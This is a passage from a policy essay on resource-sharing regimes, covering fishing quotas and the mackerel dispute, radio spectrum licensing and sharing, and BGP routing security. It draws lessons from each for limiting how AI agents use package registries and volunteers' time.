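Supporters of ITQs also expect owners to look after the fish. Reason's *One Fish, Ten Fish* argues that tradable rights are worth more when people use them with restraint. That gives owners as a group a reason to support a sensible total, but each owner still has little reason to take less than their share. Someone who owns 1% of the quota and leaves a tonne in the sea can expect to get back only about ten kilos, so somebody still has to enforce the limit.

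### Whether quotas protect fish

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) provides the best-known evidence. It compiled data on 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which only 121 had catch shares, meaning ITQs and similar systems that divide the total among users. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below 10% of its record. By that measure, fisheries with catch shares were half as likely as those without to have collapsed by 2003, as Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He'll Fish Forever* reports, and they were in better shape the longer they had used the system.

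Governments did not choose those 121 fisheries at random, though. A country with good scientists and honest inspectors is more likely to adopt catch shares, and its fish might have done well anyway. A falling catch may also reflect lower demand rather than fewer fish. Costello, Lynham and colleagues acknowledged in a 2010 follow-up, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, that later studies had both reinforced and challenged their findings.

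Isaksen and Richter (2019), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, tried to separate the effect of property rights from the effect of being well run. Their data cover more than 50 years, 800 species and 170 exclusive economic zones, the coastal waters in which a country controls fishing. Their first method compares the change in fisheries that gained property rights with the change in those that did not. If collapses rose from 10% to 12% in fisheries that gained property rights and from 10% to 20% in the others, the estimated effect would be a reduction of eight percentage points. Their second method uses a factor that makes a country more likely to adopt property rights but should not otherwise affect its fish.

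Both methods suggest that property rights make collapse less likely, but the effect varies. Isaksen and Richter found evidence that the rights work better when owners can trade them, when the species is valuable and breeds quickly, and when the country protects ownership well in general. A quota therefore still depends on a state that can enforce it.

The evidence on the race to fish is stronger. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that had not. It measured how evenly fishers spread their catch over the year and found strong evidence that catch shares lengthen the season. The Alaskan halibut season grew from a few days to about eight months after the fishery adopted ITQs in 1995.

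*Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries* (Essington, 2010) compared 15 catch share programmes with other fisheries or with their own past. On average, catch shares reduced discards but made no significant difference to the size of the stock, the rate of fishing or how closely catches matched the quota. However, several of these measures varied less from year to year under catch shares.

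These results are easier to reconcile if the total limit provides most of the protection for the stock, while individual shares mainly change how people fish. Many North American fisheries without catch shares already had a total limit, which would explain why Essington found that shares made little difference to average condition. The global comparison included many fisheries with no effective limit. Likewise, a package registry that already enforces a total limit might get steadier traffic by dividing it into shares, but not much extra protection.

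### Discards, concentration and the first allocation

Inspectors usually count the fish that boats bring ashore, which may be fewer than the boats catch. Suppose a fisher with one tonne of quota left has caught a tonne of small mackerel worth $1,000 and then finds a tonne of large ones worth $2,000. The fisher can make $1,000 more by dumping the small fish, most of them dead or dying, and keeping the large ones. New Zealand charges fishers a "deemed value" for catch above their quota. The charge has to be high enough that they can't profit from exceeding the quota, but not so high that they throw the excess overboard.

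The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fish stocks. Its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) puts mackerel discards at 37,156 tonnes in 2008, about 6% of the catch, and at 2,966 tonnes in 2024, or 0.3%. The 2024 figure covers only part of the fishery, but monitoring is set to improve. Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, reports that from 2027 the UK will require electronic monitoring on boats that fish for mackerel and similar species in its waters.

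In Copeland and Taylor's model in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, people with a right to harvest may cheat and risk punishment, so a limit protects the resource only as well as the government can monitor them. An operator sees every request agents send it, but it would still have to count the right thing. A registry that counted only completed downloads would miss the load from failed requests and retries.

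Trading also tends to concentrate quota among fewer owners. This is partly intended, because a fishery with 40 boats that needs only 20 wastes money on the rest. But the crews of the extra boats lose their jobs, and a few companies may come to control the fishery. After the American surf clam fishery introduced ITQs in 1990, its fleet shrank by about half within a few years. New Zealand limits how much of a stock's quota one owner may hold, at 35% for many species.

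The first allocation of quota causes the most bitter disputes because it gives away something valuable. New Zealand based it on past catches, after removing many part-time fishers, including many Māori, from the industry. Māori argued that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi had guaranteed them their fisheries. In a 1992 settlement, the government paid for them to buy half of Sealord, a large fishing company, and promised them 20% of the quota for any species it later added to the system.

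Iceland also based its quotas on past catches, from the early 1980s. Two fishermen who came later complained that they had to pay established owners for the right to fish. In 2007, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them by turning what began as a temporary allocation into lasting property. New deployers could make the same complaint about allowances based on past traffic.

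### Mackerel and the countries outside the deal

New Zealand can settle such disputes because its government has authority over everyone who fishes in its waters. Nobody has that authority over everyone who fishes for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic, because the fish swim between national waters and the high seas. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) lists six coastal parties that fish for them: the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia also catches mackerel, mostly in international waters.

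The countries largely accept that the total should follow scientific advice. They disagree about the shares, as the Marine Stewardship Council's *North East Atlantic quota sharing agreement in urgent need* explains, so each sets its own quota and the combined quotas exceed the advised total. They disagree partly because the users have changed. Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008, after the fish had spread into its waters in large numbers. Countries with a long record of fishing for mackerel wanted shares based on that record, while Iceland wanted shares based on where the fish now were.

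The figures that ICES has compiled show how large the gap became. NewsIreland.EU supplies the expected catch for 2026:

| Year | Most that ICES advised (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |
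| 2026 | 174,357 | No comparable figure | About 400,000 (expected) | About 129% |

Mackerel catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010. The spawning stock fell from nearly 13 million tonnes in 2014 to less than 3 million in 2025, according to The Peninsula's *EU ups mackerel quotas to match UK despite overfishing concerns* (2026).

When ICES called for the much lower limit of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, the EU proposed to adopt it. Most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which manages fishing in the region's international waters, opposed the idea, as reported in the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). In December 2025, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands made their own deal. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives a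 total of 299,010 tonnes and the following shares:

| Party | Share of the total | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| Left for the EU, Greenland and Russia | 20.55% | 61,447 |

Russia alone then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, more than the four parties had left for all three outsiders. The quotas therefore added up to more than the total limit, even without any for the EU or Greenland. World Fishing reports that Europêche, which represents the EU's fishing industry, objected that the deal left too little room for the EU's claim.

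In December 2025 the EU agreed to cut its mackerel catch by 70%, as the scientists advised. In March 2026, after talks with its neighbours failed, it settled for the 48% cut they had chosen. French fishing representatives had complained that the four parties could overfish and still sell their catch in the EU. The EU is a large, rich user with good scientific advice, but it kept to the 70% cut for little more than three months. Its retreat is the strongest warning in the mackerel dispute for a developer that hopes others will follow its example.

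The four parties have a partial defence. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reports the Faroese position that the total follows a recognised ICES principle for long-term stock management. ICES estimated that a catch of 299,010 tonnes, the four parties' total, would give the stock a 57% chance of being below its danger limit in 2027, compared with 50% at the advised catch and 65% at a catch of 435,390 tonnes. Much of the extra risk therefore came from 2026 catches on top of the four parties' total.

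In September 2026, ICES doubled the mackerel catch it advises, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. That is still about 11% less than the expected catch for 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026). Ian Gatt, who chairs a group representing Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, told Strong that the improvement vindicates the higher total for 2026. But ICES had forecast that the spawning stock would be at most 2.78 million tonnes in 2026, even with no fishing that year. It now estimates 3.2 million. No decision about the 2026 catch could have added that much, so most of the improvement probably comes from new data about the fish.

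Atlantic yellowfin tuna is a similar case to mackerel. The countries that fish for it have exceeded their total catch limit for 12 years, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree on how to divide it, as Bylett reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (2026).

### Refusing outsiders a port

A country can't usually arrest a foreign boat on the high seas, but it can turn the boat away from its ports. A catch earns nothing until somebody lands it. The Port State Measures Agreement, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization sponsored, took effect in 2016 and now binds more than 100 countries, including the EU's members. Under the agreement:

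1. A foreign fishing vessel asks for permission before it enters a port and reports what it has on board.
2. If the port's government has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, it refuses entry or admits the vessel only for inspection.
3. If inspectors find illegal fishing, the vessel may not land its fish, refuel or use most other services there.
4. The government tells the vessel's home country and other countries what it found, so that other ports can refuse the vessel too.

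Vessels can get around the agreement by landing an illegal catch at a single port with careless inspections. An honest government may also have too few inspectors to stop them.

The other NEAFC members are now using a similar method against Russia. They voted to limit its mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). They also forbade their own ships to refuel Russian vessels that exceed the limit or to take fish from those vessels at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also decided to close their ports to Russian mackerel above the limit. The measures took effect on 28 August 2026 over Russia's objection. The EU had already started on 3 July and turned vessels away during the summer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new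 crackdown* (2026).

Russian boats can still land mackerel in Russia, and Norway was not among those that had agreed to close their ports. The Commission also says Russian vessels transfer fish at sea in the area more than 100 times a year without proper monitoring. Russia's 2027 catch will be a better test of the measures than its 2026 catch, because the measures were not in force for most of 2026.

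Most agents need a model, rented servers and a way to pay. The companies that sell these could refuse deployers who break a common limit, much as ports can refuse boats that break a fishing quota. These companies have less control over someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer.

### What a quota for agents could cover

The Gordon-Schaefer model describes a stock that shrinks when people take too much of it. An overloaded registry, by contrast, can handle as many requests as before once the surge ends and its operator restarts it. The operator can also buy more servers, as GitHub has done, but no one can buy a larger mackerel stock. For most servers, a rate limit or a charge at busy times is simpler than a yearly quota and works as well.

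Volunteers' time is more like a fish stock, because overuse can reduce the future supply. If agents flood an open-source project with bug reports, its volunteers may tire and leave, and those who remain have less time to train replacements. Users can also lose trust in a package registry and stop relying on it after installing one malicious package. That trust recovers slowly, and money alone cannot restore it.

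Agents are also harder to govern than boats because copying an agent costs almost nothing, though running it does cost something. Under open access, the cost of a boat limits fishing, since owners stop arriving once another boat would lose money. The final stock in the model is c/(pq), where p is the price of fish and c is the yearly cost of a boat. If a boat cost $2,000 a year instead of $20,000, the stock would fall from 200 tonnes to 20, and 49 boats would together catch less than ten tonnes a year. With agents so cheap to copy, a resource that wears down could end up in a much worse state under open access than a fishery would. A quota would therefore have to cover everything that a deployer's agents take, across all its accounts.

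Other differences make a total limit easier to set and keep for agents than for fish. ICES has to estimate how many fish are in the sea, and its advised catch for mackerel went from 576,958 tonnes to 174,357 and then to 352,938 within three years. An operator knows its servers' capacity and can enforce a limit alone, while the countries that fish mackerel need one another's consent. Limits on agents would face the same problem if one limit had to cover many operators, or deployers in countries that reject one another's rules.

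Quotas would suit some resources much better than others:

| Resource | Does overuse do lasting damage? | Can the operator get more? | Does a quota fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's servers | Rarely | Yes, with money | Poorly, since rate limits and charges are simpler |
| A volunteer archive's servers | Rarely | Only if someone donates | Fairly well, as a share of a fixed monthly budget |
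| Time of volunteers or officials who check submissions | Yes | Slowly | Well |
| Trust in a registry's packages | Yes | Slowly | Poorly, since even one poisoned package is too many |

Suppose a project's volunteers can review 200 contributions a week and agents submit 400. The project could reserve 50 of the reviews for people and give each verified deployer a percentage of the other 150. If some volunteers left, every deployer's allowance would shrink in proportion, as New Zealand's quotas do. The project might forbid trading, because the volunteers would earn nothing when one deployer sold its allowance to another. It could instead auction the 150 reviews and pay the volunteers with the proceeds.

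The project would also have to watch for a problem like the discarding of small fish under catch quotas. A deployer allowed ten contributions has a reason to make each as large as possible, and one 5,000-line change can take longer to check than ten short ones. A quota measured in reviewing time would be harder to game than one that counts contributions.

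## Whether to assign exclusive rights or set rules for devices: radio spectrum

A fishing quota limits how much each user may take. Radio regulators have tried two other ways to deal with crowding on the spectrum, the range of radio frequencies. They have given one user an exclusive right to part of it, or opened part of it to any device that follows technical rules. Crowding causes interference: if two nearby transmitters use the same frequency at once, a receiver may not be able to pick out the intended signal. Like a server's capacity, and unlike a fish stock, a frequency is fully usable again once the crowding stops.

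### The case for owners and the case for open bands

In 1943, the US Supreme Court accepted that the government had to control broadcasting because only a limited number of stations could operate without interfering with one another. The regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), held hearings to decide which applicants deserved a licence. The economist Coase objected in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that land and labour are scarce too, yet markets allocate them. He wanted the government to auction rights to frequencies and let the owners trade them.

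*Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) stresses Coase's point that regulators should try to maximize the value of spectrum rather than minimize interference. Suppose a taxi company's radio is worth $30,000 a year to the company but costs a nearby factory $50,000 by spoiling its reception. If the taxi company owns the frequency, the factory can pay it $40,000 to stop using the radio. If the factory owns the frequency, the taxi company won't pay enough to get permission. The radio goes silent either way. But if a $10,000 filter would solve the problem, whichever company doesn't own the frequency will prefer to pay for the filter, and both can keep operating. A regulator that silenced the radio would destroy $30,000 of value to save the $10,000 cost of the filter.

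For decades, policy experts mocked the idea of auctioning spectrum licences. New Zealand held the first auction in 1989, and the United States followed in 1994. By the end of 2008, the FCC had held 73 auctions and sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion. Hazlett and colleagues use a rule of thumb to estimate that auctions had saved the country about $17 billion in waste, but they complain that the FCC puts too little spectrum under licences that let the holder decide how to use it.

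The bargaining Coase described is easy between two neighbours but not among millions. Peha (2016), in *Sharing Spectrum through Spectrum Policy Reform and Cognitive Radio*, points out that a cordless phone barely affects the neighbours, and that arranging a licence for it would probably cost far more than the phone. A group of laptops that form their own network would need a licence wherever their owners took them. Licensed spectrum also sits idle whenever its owner has nothing to send.

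Wi-Fi is the best argument for open bands. Benton Institute's *FCC Rejects an Unlicensed Spectrum Etiquette* recalls that many people opposed the FCC's decision in the 1980s to open three bands to fairly powerful devices without licences. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth developed in those bands, and their inventors never had to outbid a phone company for spectrum. In *The Spectrum Opportunity*, Werbach and Mehta (2014) propose making sharing the default and putting the burden of proof on those who want exclusive licences. But the FCC caps the power of every device in these bands, so Wi-Fi does not show that a resource can survive the kind of unlimited access that ruins fisheries.

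### Three systems in use

Under an exclusive licence, one company controls a block of frequencies in one area. The FCC's next big auction, of the Upper C-band, follows the usual steps:

1. The FCC chooses the frequencies and divides them up. LexBlog's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Auction Framework, Seeks Comment on Bidding Procedures* (2026) reports that it will sell 160 megahertz (MHz) in blocks of 20 MHz, which makes eight blocks in each area.
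2. Companies bid against one another. Bidding should start on 27 April 2027.
3. The winners have to build networks that reach enough of the population.
4. A winner can use its block, lease it or sell it, and can call on the FCC if somebody else interferes.

Such licences are expensive. According to Phillips Lytle (2026), a law firm, bidders in the 2021 C-band auction paid an average of $0.94 per MHz for each person in the licence area. At that price, a 20 MHz block covering a million people would cost $18.8 million.

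In a licence-free band, the regulator approves models of device instead of users:

1. The FCC sets technical limits for the band, above all on transmitting power.
2. A manufacturer has a laboratory measure the emissions of a sample of each new model.
3. If the model passes, a body that the FCC recognises certifies it, and the manufacturer may sell any number of identical copies.
4. Buyers switch their devices on without registering them. They have no protection from one another's interference and must not disturb licensed services.

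The third system, managed sharing, gives some users priority and lets others fill the gaps. The main American example is the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), which covers 150 MHz that the US Navy also uses for radar. 5G Technology World's *The CBRS band depends on spectrum management* describes its three tiers:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Protection from interference |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Military radars, satellite ground stations and some older broadband licensees | From both other tiers |
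| Priority access | Companies that bought a licence at auction | From general users |
| General access | Anyone with a certified radio | None |

Private companies run the databases that decide who may transmit, with the FCC's approval. A radio gets permission, and can lose it, as follows:

1. Its owner or installer registers it with a database, including its location and the height of its antenna.
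2. The radio asks for a channel. The database calculates how much interference this would cause to higher tiers and, if there is room, grants a frequency and a maximum power.
3. The radio keeps checking in with the database and has to stop transmitting if it loses contact for too long.
4. When sensors near the coast detect a Navy radar, the database has five minutes to suspend the radios in the way or move them to another frequency. A radio must obey an instruction within 60 seconds.

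Google, which runs one of the databases, explains that the limits near a protected radar apply equally to priority and general users. A company that paid for a licence can therefore lose its channel as quickly as one that paid nothing.

The system works on a large scale. Lujan and Fischer (2026), two US senators, put the number of active CBRS radios at more than 422,000 in a March letter asking the FCC to keep the current rules. They are worried about political decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* reports that a 2025 law requires the government to auction 800 MHz of spectrum and does not exempt this band. The FCC has also asked whether it should allow more powerful transmitters there. Kane (2024), in *Sharing Without Daring*, argues that in bands without military users, the government could satisfy both camps by auctioning the top tier to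 a commercial user and letting others share what that user leaves idle.

### Why devices in open bands can become greedy

A power limit does not stop a device from using more spectrum than it needs. In the 1990s, the FCC opened a band in which every device had to listen before transmitting and wait until the frequency was free. Peha and a colleague used game theory to show that a device could sometimes do better by transmitting for longer than necessary, and that a neighbouring device's best response was to transmit for considerably longer than that.

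Suppose two devices take turns transmitting for two milliseconds each, so each gets half the air time. If one starts transmitting for eight milliseconds per turn, it gets 80%. If the other does the same, they return to half each, but both now wait eight milliseconds for a turn instead of two. Either could then get more than half by going to 16.

Something similar happened with citizens' band (CB) radio, which drivers use to talk to one another. Peha (2000), in *The Path Towards Efficient Coexistence in Unlicensed Spectrum*, recounts that there was no problem until the channels filled up. Many users then bought more powerful radios, which increased the interference and led others to do the same. American police and fire services, by contrast, have shared channels with few complaints. Like the farmers in Ostrom's cases, the same few agencies deal with one another year after year, and each wants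 the others to succeed.

Regulators can discourage greed by using tight power limits or fees to keep a band underused, or by imposing an "etiquette" that penalizes greedy devices. Peha proposed making a device wait longer before transmitting again if its last transmission was long or at high power. For example, if each device had to stay silent for three times as long as it last transmitted, none could use more than a quarter of the air time, however long each transmission lasted.

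Some evidence suggests that better etiquettes would help. *Enhancing Spectrum's Value Market-Informed Congestion Etiquettes*, an FCC working paper, puts the average efficiency of the etiquette in most licence-free equipment at 42%. In its experiments, an etiquette that also used information from users averaged 70%. The FCC has nevertheless declined more than once to impose an etiquette across the open bands. Peha warned in 2000 that agreement would be possible only while use was low, because each year's new devices would add owners and manufacturers who would resist change.

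Following a standard does not guarantee equal treatment. *Experimental assessment of the backoff behavior of commercial IEEE 802.11b network cards* (Bianchi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2007) found that Wi-Fi cards from different manufacturers performed differently when competing for the same channel, even with the same laptops and careful shielding.

### When phone networks moved into Wi-Fi's band

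The open bands faced a harder test when mobile carriers, which had paid for their own frequencies, decided to move some of their traffic to the free ones. They planned to use versions of LTE, the standard behind 4G phones. One version, LTE-U, switches on and off to leave gaps for Wi-Fi. Another, LAA, listens before it transmits.

Wi-Fi users had no legal right to object to LTE-U, which lets phone networks transmit on the licence-free frequencies that Wi-Fi uses. CommLawBlog's *Wi-Fi Holds Its Breath as FCC OKs LTE-U* (2017) explains that the FCC certifies a licence-free device without checking whether it coexists with other licence-free devices. Technology Liberation Front's *Will LTE-U Mark the End of the Unlicensed Spectrum Commons* (2015) argued that LTE-U devices need not follow Wi-Fi's practice of listening before transmitting, since tens of millions of cordless phones, garage door openers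 and toys don't. New America's *WiFu Statement on Wi-Fi Alliance LTE-U Coexistence Test Plan* raises the concern that carriers would use LTE-U to weaken Wi-Fi and charge people for data they now get free. The legal argument was right, but the comparison is weak because a phone network may transmit all day, not just for a moment like a garage door opener.

The FCC encouraged the two industries to settle the matter themselves. In September 2016, after months of negotiation among dozens of companies, the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Multi-industry effort completed to ensure fair sharing of spectrum* (2016) announced a common test for LTE-U devices. CableLabs, the cable industry's research organisation, supported the result, although the negotiators had dropped several tests it considered important. The FCC certified the first LTE-U devices in February 2017. They had passed the common test. The FCC did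 not require this, according to Microwave Journal's *FCC Authorizes First LTE-U Devices, T-Mobile Plans Initial Deployment This Spring*.

Devices that follow every rule can still interfere seriously with one another. Sathya, Rochman and Ghosh (2021), in *Hidden-nodes in coexisting LAA & Wi-Fi*, set up three Wi-Fi access points in a Chicago bookstore, across from an AT&T transmitter that used LAA. Phones outside could receive both, but the two sides could barely detect each other. The strongest Wi-Fi signal reaching AT&T's transmitter had about a third of the power at which LAA waits to transmit. AT&T's signal reached the access points with less than 1% of the power at which Wi-Fi waits. Neither side waited for the other, so their signals collided at the phones.

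In the best outdoor conditions, sharing a channel cut Wi-Fi's speed by 97% and LAA's by 35%. Two Wi-Fi networks can avoid this problem by exchanging short messages before they transmit, but LAA cannot decode Wi-Fi's messages. Even when the two can detect each other, LAA holds the channel for up to eight milliseconds and Wi-Fi typically for about 2.5. If they alternated turns of those lengths, LAA would get 76% of the air time.

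The 97% figure comes from a single site where the LTE and Wi-Fi transmitters could not detect each other, so it may not be typical. Other studies also found that Wi-Fi tends to be harmed more than LTE. *Modeling and Performance Analysis of Spatially Distributed LTE-U and Wi-Fi Networks* (2019) cites work in which LTE made no allowance for Wi-Fi, and Wi-Fi lost 20% to 97% of its speed while LTE lost at most 10%.

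Engineers also disagree about what a fair division would be. *Modeling, Simulation and Fairness Analysis of Wi-Fi and Unlicensed LTE Coexistence* (2018) compares two definitions. The first gives LTE and Wi-Fi equal chances to use the channel, but LTE would then take most of the air time and leave Wi-Fi with very little speed. The second requires that Wi-Fi do as well as it would beside another Wi-Fi network. This keeps LTE below half the air time, as the LTE-U industry group recommends, when there is one Wi-Fi device, but not when there are five or more.

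### Radios that disturbed airport radar

Some devices in the open bands share frequencies with radars that warn pilots of dangerous winds near 45 airports in the United States and Puerto Rico. TV Technology's *FCC issues forfeiture notice to Towerstream* explains that these devices must detect radar and move to another frequency. From 2009, the FCC nevertheless received reports of interference, much of it from outdoor equipment that internet providers had mounted high up within sight of the radar.

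Some operators had altered their devices or switched radar detection off. On other devices, radar detection did not work well enough. The NTIA, the federal agency that manages the government's own spectrum, had engineers investigate why some devices failed to detect the airport radars (NTIA 2010). A device could pass its approval test and still miss the signal it was supposed to avoid.

FCC inspectors traced the sources with direction-finding equipment. In Colorado, they confirmed a suspect by having it switched off and on while they watched the interference. The penalties varied:

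| Company | Radar affected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | San Juan, 2010 | $25,000 |
| Skybeam | Denver, 2011 | $12,000 |
| Towerstream | Several, including New York's and Miami's, 2012 | About $202,000 (proposed) |
| Boom Solutions, Integra Wireless and WinPR | San Juan, 2019 | $25,000 each (proposed) |

The FCC proposed the largest fine for Towerstream because it had warned the company in 2009. CommLawBlog's *FCC Works Its Will on the WISP* (2013) adds that Towerstream's equipment was lawful, and that the FCC had previously treated such cases more leniently than those involving illegally modified transmitters. The three companies in Puerto Rico had turned off a feature of their devices, according to Next TV's *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems*.

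The FCC was still dealing with interference to the San Juan radar nine years after the AT&T case, so the earlier penalties had not solved the problem there. The fines may have been too small or too rare. If switching off radar detection is worth $5,000 to a provider, a $25,000 fine deters it only if the FCC catches at least one offender in five.

### What could carry over to agents

A single service, such as a package registry, already has an operator that can sell capacity or set rules, so the question of whether to create an owner hardly arises. The operator resembles what Peha calls a band manager, a licence holder that rents frequencies to others. He warns that a band manager may overcharge if its customers have nowhere else to go. The more useful lessons come from the other two systems.

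Approving an agent's design before it may connect would resemble certifying a radio device. A tester could check once that the agent limits its requests, obeys instructions to back off and asks a person before publishing anything. The approval would then cover every copy. Some people propose registering agents so that operators know who answers for each one. If approval were added to registration, operators would also know how an agent should behave.

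Software can change after the test, and radio engineers have the same problem with radios whose owners can replace the software. Peha describes a promising solution in which the device contains a limiter that new software cannot alter, and the regulator tests only the limiter. The limiter can also require regular updates and block all transmissions if it misses one.

An agent's limiter could be a separate program that all the agent's requests must pass through. It might allow 60 requests a minute and block the publishing of packages, regardless of the model's output. But a deployer who controls that program can switch it off, as the companies in Puerto Rico did with radar detection. The limiter would be more reliable if the company hosting the agent ran it, though many deployers host their own agents.

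The CBRS database is a model for permission that expires unless renewed. A registry could give each deployer a pass that lasts five minutes and stop renewing it if the deployer's agents misbehave. At 60 requests a minute, an agent could make at most 300 more requests after the decision to stop it, or fewer if the registry can cancel passes early. This would work well against overload, though not against a single poisoned package. But if the system that issues passes failed, every agent that depends on it would stop, including the harmless ones.

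### Where the comparison breaks down

A laboratory can measure a radio's power in watts and compare it with a fixed limit, and other radios of the same model will give nearly the same reading. But an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and on what it reads while it works, so the same approved agent may book one hotel room for one user and hold 5,000 for another. Peha saw this difficulty with radios that adapt to their surroundings, which become harder to test fully as their behaviour depends more on what they sense. Language models respond to almost anything that someone can write, so no test could cover more than a small part of what they might do.

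The harm that agents cause also can't be measured in a single unit. A CBRS database can estimate the interference from many radios at one location, add it up and check whether the total is too high. An operator can add up requests or server time in the same way, but can't combine requests, volunteers' hours and poisoned packages into one total. Regulators could set a separate limit for each, but an agent that stayed within all of them could still cause harm that nobody had thought to measure.

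Radio signals also fade with distance, so two towns can use the same frequency if they are far enough apart, and an inspector can track down an illegal transmitter by driving towards it. Agents can reach a registry from almost anywhere, so distance doesn't limit how many compete for it or help the operator find the one causing trouble. Interference ends when the transmitter stops, but a malicious package that an agent has published stays on other people's computers after the agent's permission runs out.

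## Whether voluntary security spreads far enough: internet routing

No single authority decides how the internet's networks exchange traffic. Each network operator chooses which security protections to adopt, and some protections mostly help other operators. Agent developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to sign their agents' requests or limit what those agents send. Network operators have made such choices for more than 20 years, so there is evidence on which protections spread when adoption is voluntary.

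### How one network's mistake can spread

The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, according to the FCC's *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress* (2024). An internet provider, a university or a cloud company may each run one. They find routes to one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which works roughly as follows:

1. A network announces to its neighbours that it can deliver traffic to a block of internet addresses.
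2. A neighbour that passes the announcement on adds its own number, so the announcement carries a list of the networks along the path.
3. A network that hears of several routes to the same block chooses one, usually by cost and then by the length of the path.
4. If one announcement covers a large block and another covers a smaller block inside it, routers follow the smaller one for the addresses it covers.

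BGP has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true, so each network has to trust what its neighbours announce, including what they repeat from networks further away.

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a smaller range within YouTube's addresses. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) recounts that Pakistan Telecom's provider, PCCW Global, accepted the announcement and passed it to the rest of the internet. Traffic to YouTube from around the world then went to Pakistan for about two hours. YouTube had done nothing wrong, and PCCW could have prevented the outage by checking what its customer announced.

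### Signing addresses and rejecting false routes

The main defence is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which requires two different parties to act. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record, called a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), that names the network allowed to announce the block. Other networks can then check announcements against these records and reject any that conflict. If no record exists, they normally accept the route, because rejecting it would cut off everyone who hasn't signed.

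Suppose network A hosts a package registry, network B mistakenly announces a smaller block within A's addresses, and network C is a carrier that hears both announcements:

| Has A signed its addresses? | Does C reject invalid routes? | Where C sends traffic for the affected addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | To B |
| No | Yes | To B, because C has no record to check |
| Yes | No | To B |
| Yes | Yes | To A |

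The registry is safe only if A and C both act. C's decision also protects smaller networks that get all their routes from C, because C never passes B's false route on to them. But C's own traffic can still be misrouted if it reaches A through another carrier that doesn't reject invalid routes.

These checks cover only a route's origin, the network at its far end. B could instead claim to be connected to A and offer a path through B to A. The route would pass because its origin would be correct. For the same block of addresses, this attracts less traffic than a false origin, because the path looks longer. It works much better if A's record permits smaller blocks than A announces. For example, if A announces 1,024 addresses as one block but its record also permits blocks of 256, B can announce one of the smaller blocks with A as the origin, and routers will choose that route over A's. APNIC's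 *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the registry that hands out addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, advises holders to permit smaller blocks only when they need them.

Attackers have used forged paths on a large scale. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reports that two networks began in June by falsely claiming to be the origin of 13 small address blocks belonging to China's three main carriers. From 19 July they left the true origin in place and inserted a false provider into the path. One snapshot showed 1,294 affected China Mobile blocks. The carriers had signed most of their addresses between April and July, so the attackers may have been adapting to the new defence, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

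A newer type of record lists a network's providers, so other networks could use it to spot a false provider. But only about 0.5% of networks had published one by early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

Attackers can also use hijacked routes to spread malicious software. Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* analyses a case in which an attacker took over addresses belonging to Softaculous, a software company, and used them to obtain a web certificate in its name. The attacker then sent a malicious update to some of the company's customers. Encryption did not protect them because the attacker had a certificate that browsers and programs trust. Encryption does help in other cases. Cimpanu (2026), in *BGP attack hijacks Bitcoin mining*, reports that an attacker has been diverting the work of Bitcoin miners since 20 November, but only from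 machines that use an older, unencrypted protocol.

### Why operators sign before they filter

Signing a record takes little effort and benefits the operator that signs. But APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) points out that a record gives little practical protection unless other networks check it. Mistakes in a record can also cause outages. When North Korea published a record for its four blocks of addresses, an error took the whole country offline, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*.

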